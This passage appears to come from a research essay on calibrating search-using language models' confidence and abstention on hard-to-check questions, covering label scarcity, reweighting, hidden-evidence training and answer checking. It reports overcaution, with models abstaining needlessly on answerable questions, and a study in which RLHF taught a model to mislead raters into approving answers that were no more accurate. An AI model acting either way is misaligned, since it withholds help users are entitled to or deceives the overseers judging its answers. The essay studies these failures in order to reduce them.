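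A developer could combine this method with the threshold calculation by estimating how often users notice errors on each type of question and putting the matching requirement in the prompt. This is still a proposal. The estimates would have to come from measurements, and the developer would still have to judge how harmful an unnoticed error is.

### Labels are rarest where they matter most

All of these rewards need labels, which are judgments of whether each answer was right. Suppose a company has 1,000 easy-to-check questions, 90% of them labelled, and 1,000 hard-to-check ones, 5% of them labelled. It can train on 900 easy questions and 50 hard ones, so hard questions make up only one in 19 training examples even though they are half of what users ask.

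The company might not notice the resulting problem. Say the model states 80% confidence in every answer and is right on 80% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones:

| | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 950 | 745 | 78% | 2 points |
| All | 2,000 | 1,300 | 65% | 15 points |

The model is 30 points too confident on hard questions, but it looks almost perfectly calibrated on the labelled questions because so few of them are hard.

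Asking ordinary raters to judge the unlabelled answers could make matters worse. A rater who cannot check the abbot's date can judge only how convincing the answer looks, and users tend to prefer answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones. If raters approve every confident answer with a citation but only half of the hedged ones, the model learns to sound confident whatever the evidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a related result, though it did not test citations. People with three minutes per question approved a model's answers more often after it had trained on human preferences, although the answers were no more accurate, and the raters' error rate rose.

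One way around the shortage of labels is to calibrate without them. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the method in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) did as well for Qwen3-8B as a method that used labels, with errors of about 0.05 for both. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, its error was 0.14, compared with 0.04 for the method that used labels. A company would need labels to find out how well the label-free method worked on its own model.

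### Counting the hard questions more

Reweighting makes each labelled question represent the unlabelled ones like it. Since 5% of the hard questions have labels, each of the 50 labelled hard questions counts 20 times (1/0.05), and each labelled easy question counts about 1.1 times (1/0.9). Each group then has a total weight of 1,000.

This corrects the balance but adds no information. With only fifty answers, accuracy on hard questions is still known only to within about 14 percentage points, and a wrong label on one of them now has as much effect as 20 wrong labels. By a standard formula for unequal weights, the 950 labels now give about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones.

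A bigger problem is that the labelled hard questions are probably the easier ones to settle. If the model is right on 70% of those 50 but only 49% of the other 950, reweighting will teach it to be about 70% confident on hard questions, even though it is right on only about half of them. Adding more weight cannot fix this, because the unlabelled questions differ from the labelled ones.

*StruMPL* (2026) tests a form of reweighting for data in which some examples are more likely to have labels than others. It caps each weight at 10 so no single example counts too much. In the example above, that cap would leave the hard questions with a third of the total weight instead of half. But StruMPL predicts values for pixels in images, and using the technique to train a language model's confidence on hard-to-check questions is still only an idea.

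### Hiding the reliable pages

Researchers can make questions with known answers harder by hiding the pages that answer them best. The model then has to work from the remaining pages, but the researchers can still check whether it is right. This remedy has had the most direct testing so far.

Damani and colleagues used a simple version. Each of their 20,000 training questions started with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. They removed two paragraphs from each question, leaving eight. In a third of the questions both removed paragraphs were relevant, in another third one was, and in the rest neither was. The model practised stating its confidence with complete, partial and missing evidence. It did not search, and the paragraphs that didn't help were irrelevant rather than unreliable.

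In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) did this with models that search. They altered a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages. For some questions, they removed the answer and searched repeatedly to make sure that nothing else revealed it, so the right response was to abstain. For others, they left the answer in place and added up to eight paraphrased copies of a short claim, which was either true or false. The true and false versions differed only in the answer, so the model could not tell them apart by style.

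Ordinary training on right answers made the model much worse at recognising missing evidence. Its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% on questions whose answers Yang and colleagues had removed from the collection. A model of the same size trained with their own method abstained on 37.6% of these questions, but also on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was still there. That gap of about ten points is no larger than the gap for some models without this training. A Llama model did better, abstaining on 52.5% of the questions with missing evidence and 25.0% of the others.

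Other results were more encouraging. When the collection contained eight copies of a false claim, the model switched to that claim on 29% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 68% after ordinary training. Across seven standard question sets, it was right on 47% of the questions it answered rather than declined, compared with 37% after ordinary training.

The penalty for errors in this training was only 0.10 points. When the model has found the evidence, the threshold formula gives 0.10/1.10, so answering has a higher expected score than not answering once confidence exceeds just 9%. A threshold of 79% would need a penalty 37 times as large, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

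Hiding pages about well-known subjects may also make the model overconfident about obscure ones. If researchers hide the best pages on Claude Shannon's date of birth, the model may recall the date from its earlier training and learn that scarce sources do no harm. Forum posts are also more often right about Shannon than about the abbot, so a model trained on posts about Shannon would be too confident about the abbot.

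Questions that historians have only recently settled might better resemble those that are hard to check. If a newly published register gives the dates of 200 abbots, researchers could show the model only web pages from before its publication and use the register for the labels. None of the studies above does this. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is another starting point, because human annotators marked which documents contain the evidence and the final answer for each of its difficult questions. Researchers could hide those documents and keep the rest.

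### Checking a sample

Experts could instead label a random sample of the hard questions, which would avoid favouring those that are easy to settle. Checking 200 of the 950 unlabelled questions would give the model's accuracy on them to within about seven percentage points. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 67 hours. *BrowseComp-Plus* required its annotators to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up on missing evidence, so the total could be much higher. The experts would also be unable to settle some of the questions.

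AI could check many more answers, but its mistakes would become part of the training. In Xie and colleagues' study of abstention in search-using models, the AI judge agreed with human verdicts 84% of the time. If a judge got 16% of its verdicts wrong at random, answers that are right 90% of the time would appear right only 77% of the time, and the model would learn to be underconfident. On obscure questions, the errors may not be random. If the judge finds the same forum post as the model, it will approve the post's mistake, and the model will learn to be overconfident.

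*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) illustrates how much label checking can matter. It describes training an image question-answering model on examples the model had previously failed. An audit of 100 such failures found that 37 had wrong labels. Training on committee-approved labels raised accuracy well above the original model's 87.4%, but training without the committee lowered it to 80.8%.

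A sensible plan would use both AI judges and experts to check answers. If an AI judge approves 80% of answers to hard questions but experts confirm only 60% in a random sample, the judge's approval rate is about 20 points too high. The company could correct the average and look for the kinds of source that mislead the judge. The studies above test parts of this process, but none tests all of it on obscure web questions.

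### Needless hedging and small sources

A model trained this way can hedge even when it has a good answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, took questions to which a model had replied "I don't know" and had it try them again. On some of these questions, when the model did answer, it was nearly always right. Yang and colleagues saw a much worse case when they kept the usual division by spread in their training. Within 50 steps, the model was abstaining on 61% to 79% of the questions it could have answered from the collection.

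Training can also leave a model too willing to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) presents a method meant to teach search-using models to abstain, but when Yang and colleagues tested the resulting model with its usual prompt, it never abstained on questions with missing evidence.

Milder rewards for abstaining seem to avoid most of the damage. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. He and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, setting a low confidence threshold for answering removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. CalibraRL addresses the problem more directly by reducing the reward for "I don't know" when most of the model's other attempts at the same question are right.

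Even a perfectly calibrated model that warns users when it is unsure will put warnings on some correct answers. If it warns whenever its confidence is below 79%, then at 70% confidence it flags 70 right answers for every 30 wrong ones. Under the scoring used earlier, those warnings are worthwhile if users notice only 10% of errors, since stating all 100 answers flatly would score 70 − 30 × 3.7 = −41 points. If users notice 80%, stating them flatly would score 70 − 30 × 1.6 = 22 points, and the warnings would do more harm than good.

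The threshold itself does not penalise small sites. In the earlier example of a lone page whose other facts the model could test, the date had a 78% chance of being right before any tests, just below the 79% threshold, and a 92% chance after five facts checked out. A model that does this checking could therefore answer from a careful history society's page without hedging.

If the training examples always hide the archive's page and leave only bad pages, the model can learn to assume that small, unfamiliar sites are wrong. Some examples should therefore leave only a page from a small site that is right. Researchers should also count how often the model adds warnings to expert-confirmed claims from small sites.
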